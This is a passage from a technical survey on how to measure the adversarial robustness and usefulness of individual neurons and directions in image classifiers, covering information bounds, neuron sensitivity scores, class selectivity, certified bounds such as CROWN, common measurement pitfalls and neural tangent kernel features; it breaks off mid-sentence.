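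Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this score, and computing it requires no labels. But a neuron can score well by carrying information about the image that doesn't help identify the class. For example, a neuron that tracks average brightness would score well because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can barely change brightness, but it would help little in telling a truck from a frog.

To estimate the score, Zhu and colleagues alternated between training a small network to estimate the information and running PGD on the images to lower that estimate. They scored all 128 neurons in the second convolutional layer of another small network and averaged the results over two standard and two adversarially trained versions. Neurons in the adversarially trained versions were clearly less vulnerable, even in this early layer. Zhu and colleagues report that the difference is more distinct in higher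 layers.

Worst-case information also limits every classifier that reads the representation, whatever its form or training. If the classes are equally common,

accuracy under attack ≤ (worst-case information + ln 2) / ln(number of classes)

The proof combines two standard results. A classifier can't often be right unless its output carries enough information about the label (Fano's inequality), and no later computation can restore information that the representation has lost (the data-processing inequality).

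Zhu and colleagues applied this limit to the class scores of CIFAR-10 networks. The best adversarially trained one, a DenseNet121, kept 1.08 nats of information (nats are units based on the natural logarithm), so no classifier reading those scores could exceed (1.08 + 0.69) / 2.30 = 77.0% accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained networks they tested reached about 50%. For standard networks, the worst-case information was close to zero, which gives a limit of about 30%. Guessing gives 10%, so the formula can rule out high robust accuracy but not modest accuracy. The 77% is an estimate because the inputs to the formula are estimates.

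Applying the limit to single neurons requires care. A layer carries at most the sum of its neurons' information, so no head can be robust if one attack leaves every neuron with little information. Scoring neurons separately doesn't show that such an attack exists, because each neuron has its own worst attack and an attacker may be unable to carry out all of them on the same image.

### How little a neuron must change to alter the output

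*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) scores each neuron by Δ, the smallest change to its output that changes the predicted class while every other neuron in the layer stays fixed. A low Δ means the neuron is sensitive. Computing Δ doesn't require attacking the image, so the score doesn't depend on an attack norm or budget.

For the penultimate layer, Δ has an exact formula. Raising the neuron by δ adds δ times its weight to each class score, so the correct class y and a competing class k draw level when

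Δ = (score of y − score of k) / (weight for k − weight for y)

If "truck" leads "frog" by 4, and the neuron's weights are 0.5 for frog and −0.3 for truck, the neuron's activation must rise by 4 / 0.8 = 5 to close the gap. If the result is negative, the activation must fall.

Suri and Evans compared VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and found similar distributions of Δ in the standard and adversarially trained networks, with many low values in both. They then turned the score into an attack. For a chosen neuron, they searched within the budget for an image that gives the same output the network would give if that neuron alone moved by Δ. In a 16-neuron attack, they ran this search separately for the 16 most sensitive neurons and counted a success if any of the runs worked. The table gives success rates at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

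| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary PGD | 1 neuron | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 71.2% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| Trained for low sensitivity | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

On ImageNet, at half this budget, attacks using one neuron succeeded 98.1% of the time against a standard ResNet-50, but 31.9% of the time against one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The paper's title overstates what these attacks show, because a success doesn't mean that one neuron fooled the network. The neuron determines the target output, but the search can reach that output by changing any of the neurons.

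The last row of the table is for a network trained with a penalty on large differences in the head's weights and on any neuron that dominates a class score. It kept 92.9% clean accuracy. Suri and Evans describe it as more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the network trained on such attacks, based on ordinary PGD. The results of their own 16-neuron attack contradict this. That attack succeeds on 66.9% of images, compared with 49.5% for PGD, so PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples.

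Suri and Evans first hoped to gain robustness by deleting sensitive neurons. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, while removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, changed almost nothing. The same happened in standard and adversarially trained networks. Suri and Evans thought this contradicted the account of robust and useful features given by Ilyas and colleagues. But a low Δ reflects a large weight in the head, so the classifier relies most on these neurons, and deleting them should hurt performance. The definition of a non-robust feature instead concerns whether an attacker can reverse the feature by changing the image.

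### Why the results don't conflict

The scores based on attacked images all improve after adversarial training, while the distribution of Δ hardly changes. A short calculation shows how both can be true. Let mᵢ be the amount by which an attack moves penultimate neuron i, and let Δᵢ be the change in that neuron alone that would bring class k level with the correct class. Class k overtakes the correct class when

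Σ mᵢ / Δᵢ > 1

Each term is the share of the lead that the attack removes through one neuron. Li et al. and Zhang et al. measured the size of the movements, m, while Suri and Evans measured Δ. Adversarial training can make a network robust by shrinking the movements, even if every Δ stays the same.

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, each with a Δ of 5. An attack that moves every neuron by 0.01 in the harmful direction gives a sum of 1.02, just enough to change the label. If adversarial training reduces the movement to 0.003, the sum is 0.31 and the label stays the same. The vulnerability comes from the head adding up many movements that are too small to notice individually, as in the sums of weak pixel patterns that Goh constructed.

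Suri and Evans's attacks fit this explanation. Although Δ had similar distributions across training methods, one-neuron attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget succeeded at most about half as often on the adversarially trained networks, because the images needed to produce the target outputs were harder to reach. The distributions were compared using smoothed, rescaled histograms from one network per training method, so moderate differences in Δ are still possible.

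The formula also suggests why Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing improved accuracy under attack so little. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced neuron sensitivity well below the level of adversarial training, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.2 points. Reducing average movement helps only to the extent that the movement was in a direction that causes the head to give a wrong answer.

### Class selectivity

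None of these scores measures how a neuron's activation relates to the classes. Class selectivity does, though in a limited way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, averaged each channel's activation over the images of each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean activation over the other classes. A neuron that averages 1.0 on trucks and 0.25 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

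They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small images) and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized selectivity. Networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy under the FGSM and PGD adversarial attacks. Networks with lower selectivity kept more under ordinary image corruptions, such as noise and changes in contrast. In ResNet-18, penalizing selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%.

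The relationship also holds in the other direction. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks on PGD adversarial examples, the neurons' average class selectivity was higher than in standard networks, and it rose more when the training attack was stronger.

A more selective neuron isn't necessarily more useful, because the index depends only on average activations. If the activations in the example vary widely from image to image, the neuron may separate trucks from other images poorly despite its score of 0.6. Selectivity can also rise because neurons activate less. Lowering every activation in the example by 0.2 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.88 without adding any information. This effect may account for part of the increase, since Suri and Evans observed that adversarial training sets more penultimate activations to zero.

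Leavitt and Morcos also measured the ℓ2 norm of each neuron's gradient with respect to the image, which is its sensitivity to very small ℓ2 changes. Neurons in low-selectivity networks were more sensitive on average than those in high-selectivity networks, and their sensitivity varied less between images and between neurons. They propose that attackers can more easily exploit neurons that respond consistently to perturbations.

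Their PGD attack was probably weak because its step size was only 0.0001, with a nominal budget of 16/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack would need more than 600 steps to reach the edge of the budget, and the 40-step version they used to analyse activations could change a pixel by only about 1/255. They did check that vanishing gradients don't fully explain the advantage of selective networks.

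### What single neurons respond to

Engstrom and colleagues visualized the neurons. They trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, once in the ordinary way and once against ℓ2 attacks. Starting from a random photograph or from noise, they then ran gradient steps on the pixels to maximize the activation of a neuron in the penultimate layer, without extra terms to make the result look natural.

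In the adversarially trained network, this process produced recognizable patterns. A given neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. Engstrom and colleagues labelled one neuron "stripes" and another "red limbs". They could add stripes to a photograph while preserving its original content by stopping the process as soon as the chosen neuron was more active than any other in the layer.

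In the standard network, the activation rose just as easily, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting point. This agrees with the sensitivity measurements, since large changes in activation required little visible change to the image. Earlier researchers got clearer pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues point out that such constraints make it hard to tell what the neuron responds to from what the constraint adds, and that even with them, pictures for neurons in the penultimate layer rarely show a consistent concept.

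A recognizable pattern doesn't show how useful or robust a neuron is. The optimization could move the input far outside any small perturbation budget, and nobody measured how well "stripes" predicts one of the nine classes or at what ε an attacker could reverse that correlation. A neuron that responds to a recognizable pattern may be of little use for predicting the label, or it may be useful but have a small critical radius.

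## How a single-feature score can mislead

The scores in the last two sections depend on the attack, the scaling of the feature and which features the researcher chose. The resulting errors can make a feature look more or less robust than it is, and a few affect whether a layer appears to contain two groups of features.

### Weak attacks

A weak attack overstates robust usefulness, and if it works less well on one network than on another, it can even reverse a comparison.

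Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, report such a reversal for whole networks. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 36.4% accuracy with batch normalization and 49.3% without it. Under the single-step FGSM attack at ε = 4/255, it kept 38.1% with batch normalization and 28.2% without it, so the normalized network looked more robust. But every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the normalized network's true accuracy at 4/255 can't exceed 36.4%. FGSM missed adversarial examples that PGD had found with a quarter of the ε. A single step follows the gradient at the starting image, which is reliable only where the loss is close to linear, and batch normalization makes the loss less linear.

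A neuron's gradient can also change direction within the budget. The simplest check is to keep doubling the number of steps and random restarts until the average stops falling.

PGD can also overestimate the robustness of neurons that end in a ReLU, because the gradient is exactly zero when the ReLU's input is negative. For example, the truck neuron from the previous section has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. If the ReLU's input is −0.2 on a frog image, the activation is 0 and y · z is 0.63. If some change within the budget raises the input to 1.3, the true worst case is −1.0, but PGD started from the clean image stays there and returns 0.63.

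A gradient-based attack can make a neuron look more robust than it is, because a ReLU that is off has zero gradient and gives the attack no direction to follow. This error arises only when the attacker wants to switch on a neuron that is off, so it inflates the scores of rarely active neurons most. Suri and Evans saw more zero activations after adversarial training, so the error could exaggerate how much adversarial training helps. Attacking the ReLU's input instead avoids the problem. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the change that raises the input most also gives the highest activation. Many networks average the ReLU outputs over positions in the image, and then this holds only for each position separately. For these networks, the attack can first use the ReLU inputs to switch some positions on and then increase the average directly.

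### Attacks on the whole network

Several neuron scores in the previous section came from an attack on the network's loss, which can understate how much an attacker could change each neuron's activation.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack on the loss moves the image along the classifier's weight vector. This shifts a feature with weights a by ε‖a‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between a and the classifier's weights, while an attack on the feature itself shifts it by ε‖a‖. Against the classifier x₁ + 10x₂ from the worked example, the attack on the loss moves x₁ by 0.05 out of a possible 0.5. The resulting score depends as much on how the classifier weights x₁ as on how sensitive x₁ is. If θ is more than 90°, the attack moves the feature towards the correct label.

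Averaging over images doesn't help when the attack targets the prediction instead of the feature being scored. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) measures how far the neurons linked to each class move when an attack changes the prediction, and uses the average change because a few unusual images can determine the peak. The average is a sensible choice and agrees with the definition of robust usefulness, but the attack still isn't aimed at the neurons being measured.

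Attacking every neuron takes a lot of compute. A random sample of 50 neurons from a layer of 512 needs 100 attacks per image at each budget, and comparing the results with those from an attack on the loss shows how large the error is. An attack on the loss is still the right tool for finding out what happens inside a network during an ordinary attack, but it doesn't measure each neuron's worst case.

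### Adding up separate worst cases

Adding up the worst-case drop in each feature can overstate the worst case for the classifier, even if the attack on each neuron is optimal. Take the features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and suppose an attacker can change the input by at most ε in ℓ2 norm. Each feature has a weight vector of length √2, so the attacker can lower each by 1.41ε, for a total of 2.83ε. But the sum of the features is 2x₁, which the attacker can lower by only 2ε. The totals differ because the best attack on x₁ + x₂ lowers both inputs equally, which leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged.

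The discrepancy grows with the number of features. If 512 features have orthogonal unit weight vectors, their separate drops total 512ε, but an attacker can lower their sum by only √512 · ε, or about 22.6ε. A robust classifier can therefore consist entirely of non-robust features. For example, the sum of 100 independent inputs, each with a critical radius of 0.1, has an ℓ2 critical radius of 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reverse any one input but not the sum. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sum is no more robust than a single input.

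The total of the separate worst cases is still a guaranteed upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Estimating the real damage requires treating the weighted sum as one feature. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this by bounding the maximum of an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons, so the same method covers a neuron, a direction or a class score.

### Bounds on a neuron's output

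A bound is a proven limit on how far any attack could change a neuron's activation. A loose bound makes the neuron look less robust than it is, while a weak attack makes it look more robust. The true value must lie between the change the attack achieves and the bound.

Finding the exact range of a network's output is hard. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification, which means proving a property for every input in a given set, is NP-hard in general. Approximate bounds take much less computation. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit and works out the limits of every neuron, layer by layer. At each neuron it adds up the inputs' separate worst cases, even though these may not be able to occur together, so the intervals widen quickly with depth.

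*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) applies such intervals to a runtime monitor for a self-driving system. The monitor raises a warning when a late-layer neuron's value falls outside its range on the training images. Cheng replaced each training value with the neuron's guaranteed interval under small changes, so an image close to the training data can't set off a warning. In a laboratory test on a track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions about as often as before. The intervals don't use labels, so they measure only sensitivity.

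A tighter method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It works as follows:

1. Find limits l and u for the input of each ReLU, starting with the first layer.
2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If u is at most 0, it always outputs zero.
3. Otherwise, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins its values at l and u. The lower line is either zero or the input itself, whichever fits more closely.
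4. Substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the neuron lies between two linear functions of the pixels.
5. Calculate the lowest and highest values of those functions within the budget.

The last step uses the same dual norm as Goh's formula for linear features. Because CROWN substitutes before taking the worst case, opposing terms in the weighted sum cancel. For x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, it returns the correct 2ε. The looseness comes from the third step. If a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0.

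The second step also settles the problem of ReLU neurons without a gradient. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) classifies a ReLU as inactive if its upper bound is at most zero, and as unstable if its bounds allow it to be either active or inactive. PGD's failure to move a neuron is the correct result if the neuron is inactive, but may be an error if it is unstable.

The limits can be turned into a score by standardizing them as before, using the lower limit of the activation on truck images and the upper limit, with its sign reversed, on the others. In the previous section's example, attacks lowered the truck neuron to 0.9 on a truck image and raised it to 1.7 on a frog image, which gave an average score of −0.5. If the guaranteed limits are 0.7 and 2.1, the scores are 0.25 and −2.0, with an average of −0.88. The true worst-case average for these two images then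 lies between −0.88 and −0.5, so an attacker can certainly reverse the neuron on them. If the range had included zero, we would not know whether an attacker could.

Verification methods that bound a network's output will often fail to certify robustness at the usual perturbation budgets. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, one such method, CROWN, could rule out a switch to a randomly chosen wrong class only for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4/255 on average, about a twentieth of the common 8/255 budget. The shortfall reflects both the network's real vulnerability and the looseness of the bounds. The calculation took 17 seconds per image on one processor thread, whereas an exact method could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

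*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) later extended this type of bound to any node in a general network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current verifiers on shared benchmarks and hardware. Researchers can extract bounds on individual neurons from the leading family of verifiers, which includes α,β-CROWN, so the main obstacle to certified neuron scores is loose bounds.

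Noise offers another route that works for a network of any size. *Detection as Regression* (2020) replaces a function's value with a percentile of its values when Gaussian noise is added to the input. For the median, noise of standard deviation σ and an ℓ2 budget ε, the result under attack stays between the percentiles

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

of the noisy values for the clean image, where Φ is the normal distribution function. If ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The guarantee covers the noise-smoothed version of the neuron, which may be less useful than the original and is certainly a different feature.

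A guarantee for the whole feature vector is less informative about individual features. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked vectors of a smoothed image encoder stays above a level such as 0.5. In a vector of 512 values of equal size, reversing the sign of one value lowers the cosine only to 0.996, and reversing 128 lowers it only to 0.5.

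Another option is to build the limit into the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, survey networks whose layers have a fixed Lipschitz constant, which caps how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a neuron has constant L and standard deviation s, its robust usefulness is at least its usefulness minus εL/s. Because this bound depends on the ratio L/s, a small L does not show that the neuron is robust if s is also small.

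### Scale and basis

A neuron whose output has a small range looks robust if the output isn't standardized. Dividing a neuron's output by ten and multiplying its weights in the head by ten leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but the same attack now moves the output only a tenth as far. Standardizing the output before measuring robustness corrects this.

Standardizing a neuron that hardly varies means dividing by a standard deviation close to zero, which turns tiny changes in activation into huge scores. When Suri and Evans ranked the 512 penultimate-layer neurons of their networks by Δ, those beyond about the 400th were nearly constant over the dataset, and the success of attacks on them followed no clear pattern. A study should set a minimum standard deviation in advance and report how many neurons fell below it. As with linear features, the standard deviation cancels out of the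 critical radius, and with balanced classes the mean does too.

No rescaling helps with the choice of basis. Let h be the penultimate vector and W the head's weight matrix, so that the class scores are Wh. Any rotation R gives a new layer Rh and a new head WRᵀ with exactly the same class scores, since RᵀR is the identity. Every image gets the same label and every attack has the same effect, but the individual units are different features. The table shows what happens to x₁ and x₂ after a rotation by 45 degrees, for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

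| Unit | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.71 | −2.83 | 0.1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Only one of the two units is robust before the rotation, but both are robust afterwards, even though the layer carries the same information and the classifier is the same. A count of non-robust neurons, or a gap between two groups of neurons, may therefore result from the choice of axes rather than from the information in the layer.

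The axes of a real layer aren't arbitrary, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and training may give single neurons a special role. A researcher can test whether it has by rotating the axes at random many times and scoring the new units. If the neurons' scores form two clusters and the rotated units' scores don't, the clusters are specific to the neurons. If the two sets of scores look alike, they give no reason to treat single neurons, rather than other directions, as the network's features.

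### Picking the best of many neurons

Large layers contain neurons that correlate with a label by chance. On 1,000 images, the correlation between an uninformative neuron and the label has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Among 2,048 such neurons, the largest correlation in either direction will be about 0.11. This is larger than the real usefulness of 0.10 that each of the 100 weak inputs had in the earlier example of a useful sum. Searching over ten classes as well raises the largest chance correlation to about 0.13.

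Choosing each neuron's sign has a similar but smaller effect. If the researcher flips the sign of every negatively correlated neuron and measures usefulness on the same images, uninformative neurons will have an average usefulness of about 0.025.

Selection also distorts measured sensitivity. The most sensitive 10% of neurons on one set of images will usually look less extreme on another, since some of them were selected by chance. Choosing neurons, signs and classes on one set of images and reporting scores from another corrects for this, because a neuron selected only by chance has an expected correlation of zero on the second set. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search shows how good a score chance alone can produce.

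Keeping the lowest value over several restarts of an attack is legitimate, by contrast, because every restart produces a real change within the budget.

### Usefulness and sensitivity in one number

A feature's robust usefulness is lower if it predicts the label less well or if an attacker can change its value more. A feature with usefulness 0.8 that loses 0.7 under attack has the same robust usefulness, 0.1, as one with usefulness 0.3 that loses 0.2. Reporting each feature's usefulness without an attack separately from its loss under attack distinguishes the two cases.

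Benz and colleagues tried to make this separation for entire networks. They took clean accuracy as the usefulness of a network's features and accuracy under attack as their robust usefulness. For robustness on its own, they used a measure of local linearity that they called local input gradient similarity:

average of cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + ν, y) )

Here L is the network's loss and ν is a small random change, by default Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way after the change. Earlier work had linked this kind of linearity to adversarial robustness.

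They applied the measure to batch normalization. Adding it raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25:

| Network and data | Clean, without → with | Attacked, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% → 93.7% | 34.0% → 28.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 29.2% → 9.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.6% → 73.4% | 15.6% → 6.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.6% → 76.5% | 28.0% → 19.5% |

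In standard training on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity fell over time and was much lower throughout with batch normalization. In adversarial training, it stayed near 1 with or without batch normalization. Rewarding high similarity during standard training greatly raised accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Benz and colleagues concluded that batch normalization shifts a network towards non-robust features.

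They also trained networks on the modified datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. On the "robust" images, similarity stayed above 0.9. On adversarial images with random target labels, the network with batch normalization learned nothing for about 25 epochs (passes through the data), then its accuracy rose and its similarity fell sharply. The network without batch normalization never did better than chance. In another dataset, the robust content of each image matched one class and the perturbation matched a different one. The network with batch normalization at first followed the robust content, agreeing with it on about 80% of test images, but later followed the perturbations more often. The network without batch normalization followed the robust content throughout training.

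The experiments are good evidence that batch normalization helps networks learn from adversarial perturbations. They separate robustness from usefulness less convincingly, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient. For a linear classifier of two classes, the loss gradient always points along the weight vector, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂ both score 1, although their critical radii differ by a factor of ten. Cosine similarity describes how the loss curves near an image, not how far an attacker can move any particular feature.

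Benz and colleagues interpret similarity as the ratio of robust to non-robust features in a network, which assumes that each feature is either one or the other. A network whose features all gradually became more fragile during training could produce the same declining curve.

### One budget and one norm

A score at a fixed ε is one point on a curve, and the curves of two features can cross, so the choice of ε can change which feature ranks higher. Suppose one linear feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and a critical radius of 0.4, and another has a usefulness of 0.5 and a critical radius of 1. At ε = 0.1, their robust usefulness is 0.60 and 0.45. At ε = 0.3, the order reverses, with scores of 0.20 and 0.35. At ε = 0.5, the first feature is non-robust, while the second still scores 0.25.

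The choice of norm can change which of two features is more robust. For example, one feature might be a single pixel whose average product with the label is 0.05, and another the sum of 100 pixels whose average products with the label are 0.02 each. Under an ℓ2 budget, their critical radii are 0.05 and 0.2, so the sum is four times as robust. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the radii are 0.05 and 0.02, so the single pixel is more robust.

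Evaluations of whole classifiers often have the same weakness of testing only one perturbation budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major conferences gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) had already proposed plotting robustness against perturbation size and studied how the curve's shape can depend on the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that such curves should be the main evaluation tool.

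For a layer, it helps to plot the fraction of its useful features that remain robust as ε increases. The curve would have a flat stretch in the middle if the features fell into two well-separated groups by robustness, and would decline steadily if their robustness varied continuously.

### A reporting checklist

- Name the layer, the basis, and whether the feature comes before or after the ReLU and any averaging over positions.
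- Give the class balance, the standardization and the number of nearly constant units left out.
- State what the attack targets, with its steps and restarts, and show that more of either changes little.
- Report usefulness and the loss under attack separately, at several budgets and preferably in two norms.
- Choose features, signs and classes on different images from those used for the scores.
- Compare the scores with shuffled labels and with random rotations of the layer.
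- Where bounds are affordable, report them beside the attack results.
- For any claim about a group of features or the whole classifier, attack the weighted sum directly.

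## Scoring directions: kernel and covariance eigenvectors

Rotating a layer changes the scores of its units but not the classifier, so single neurons may be an arbitrary choice of features. An alternative is to score directions, which are weighted combinations of units, chosen from the data. A common choice is the eigenvectors of the layer's covariance matrix. The first eigenvector is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

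Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the values of its eigenvector features. If a rotation R turns every activation vector h into Rh, it also turns each eigenvector u into Ru, and (Ru)·(Rh) = u·h. However, the features depend on the scale of each unit. Enlarging one unit's activations pulls the first eigenvector towards that unit, even if smaller weights in the head keep every prediction the same.

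Goh's singular vectors were directions of this kind in pixel space. The same idea applies to the function a whole network computes and to its penultimate layer.

### Splitting a prediction with the neural tangent kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, defined features without referring to any layer. They started from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly training on one image affects a network's output for another. For a network with weights w and a single output f, the kernel is

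Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

If a small gradient step on x′ changes the output for x′, the output for x changes in proportion to Θ(x, x′). The kernel normally changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, it stays fixed. A network trained on squared error then has an exact formula:

f(x) = Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

Here X is the set of n training images and Y is the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each training image, and Θ(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training images.

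This matrix has n eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvector contains one number per training image. Tsilivis and Kempe used them to split the prediction into n functions, which they treated as the network's features:

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(x, X)vᵢ · vᵢᵀY

The functions add up to the full prediction. The factor vᵢᵀY measures how closely the labels match the pattern vᵢ.

A case with two training images shows why the eigenvalue matters. Suppose one is a car (+1) and the other a plane (−1), the kernel value of each image with itself is 1, and the value between them is 0.8. One eigenvector has equal entries and eigenvalue 1.8, but the labels don't match it at all. The other has entries of opposite sign and eigenvalue 0.2, so it supplies the whole prediction:

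f(x) = 5 · [Θ(x, car) − Θ(x, plane)]

If the kernel value between the two images were 0.2, the eigenvalue would be 0.8 and the factor would be 1.25 instead of 5. An attack that changes the difference in brackets by 0.1 would then move the prediction by 0.125 instead of 0.5. The prediction is more sensitive when the kernel value is high because the function has to be steep to separate images that are similar under the kernel.

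Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) later proved a general version in *Robust Feature Inference*. Under a smoothness assumption, an attack can change fᵢ by at most an amount proportional to 1/λᵢ. This is an upper limit, so a feature with a small eigenvalue can be fragile but isn't necessarily.

The eigenvalue also sets how fast the network learns each function. After training time t at learning rate η, fᵢ has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of its final size. A function with eigenvalue 0.2 therefore takes four times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 0.8.

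### The map of kernel features

Tsilivis and Kempe computed these functions for a two-class task, distinguishing cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images. They scored each function's usefulness and robustness on held-out images. Usefulness was the function's accuracy when used alone as a classifier, where guessing gives 50%. Robustness was its accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, aimed at that function rather than the full prediction.

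They plotted the 100 functions with the largest eigenvalues and found that:

- Those with the very largest eigenvalues tended to be robust.
- Many others were useful but had little or no accuracy left under attack.
- The plots for fully connected kernels with one to five layers and convolutional kernels with one or two layers looked much alike.

The results on MNIST, with all ten digits, were similar.

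They also drew the gradient of each function with respect to the image. Among the first five, the fourth seemed to follow the dominant colour of the image and the fifth its horizontal edges. The gradients of the useful, non-robust functions looked like noise.

Together, the map and the learning speeds suggest that a network in standard training fits robust features first and then gains further accuracy from fragile ones. This agrees with Goh's plot of truck and frog images, where the patterns with the most variation were also the most robust. But Goh saw no useful, non-robust features among his singular vectors, while the kernel functions include many. One reason could be that a kernel function is nonlinear in the pixels and can combine many weak patterns, as Goh's constructed feature did.

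Tsilivis and Kempe use a looser standard for robustness than Ilyas and colleagues, who define it by correlation with the label. Tsilivis and Kempe call a useful feature non-robust only if its accuracy under attack is close to zero, so a feature with 80% accuracy on clean images and 20% under attack counts as robust. But if we replace the feature's value by its sign, its average product with the label under attack is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which makes it non-robust by the correlation definition. For signs, the correlation threshold is 50% accuracy under attack, and using it would class more of the features on the map as non-robust. Tsilivis and Kempe note that the boxes they shaded around the useful, robust features are arbitrary, so the boxes are not evidence of a gap between two groups.

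The single-step attack may also have made some functions look too robust. This is somewhat less of a concern for the full kernel. When Tsilivis and Kempe attacked it with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, then tested the resulting images on smaller kernels, the accuracy curves for the two attacks overlapped. They didn't report the same comparison for single functions.

The map describes fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks. Tsilivis and Kempe tested the link to real networks by training two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units at a small learning rate. The networks' loss gradients closely matched the kernel's throughout training. Adversarial examples computed from the kernel alone lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks on the networks themselves, eventually reducing accuracy to 0%. This supports using the kernel to study very wide networks trained in this way.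 At ordinary widths and learning rates, a network's kernel changes a great deal during training, so its features may not resemble those on the map.

### Keeping only the robust functions

If the fragile functions cause the vulnerability, removing them should give a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the functions by accuracy under attack and built a series of classifiers from the most robust function, the two most robust, and so on. They attacked each classifier directly with FGSM and PGD.

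On cars against planes, this gave some robustness, with the most at an intermediate number of functions. On the ten MNIST digits, at ε = 0.3, no number of functions gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough for robust classification, and that adversarial training or some other change to the data seems necessary, at least for the models they studied.

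The loose standard for robustness may be part of the reason. Suppose three functions of equal size each keep 30% accuracy under attack, but on different images. If one perturbation can achieve all three attacks at once, at least two of the functions are wrong on every image, and their sum has 0% accuracy. Under the correlation definition, robust functions cannot add up to a non-robust one. An attack can damage the sum by no more than the total of the worst cases for its parts, so if every part keeps a positive average product with the label, the sum does too. The classifier could still be wrong on many images, because a minority of large values can make the average positive.

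The failure on MNIST doesn't contradict the results Ilyas and colleagues got with their "robust" dataset, because they took their features from an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training can create new features, while removing fragile functions from a standard kernel leaves only functions the kernel already contained.

### How the kernel changes in adversarial training

To see whether it does, Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once on 20-step PGD examples at ε = 8/255. They recomputed the kernel from the network's current weights as training went on, and measured how far it had rotated between two points in training:

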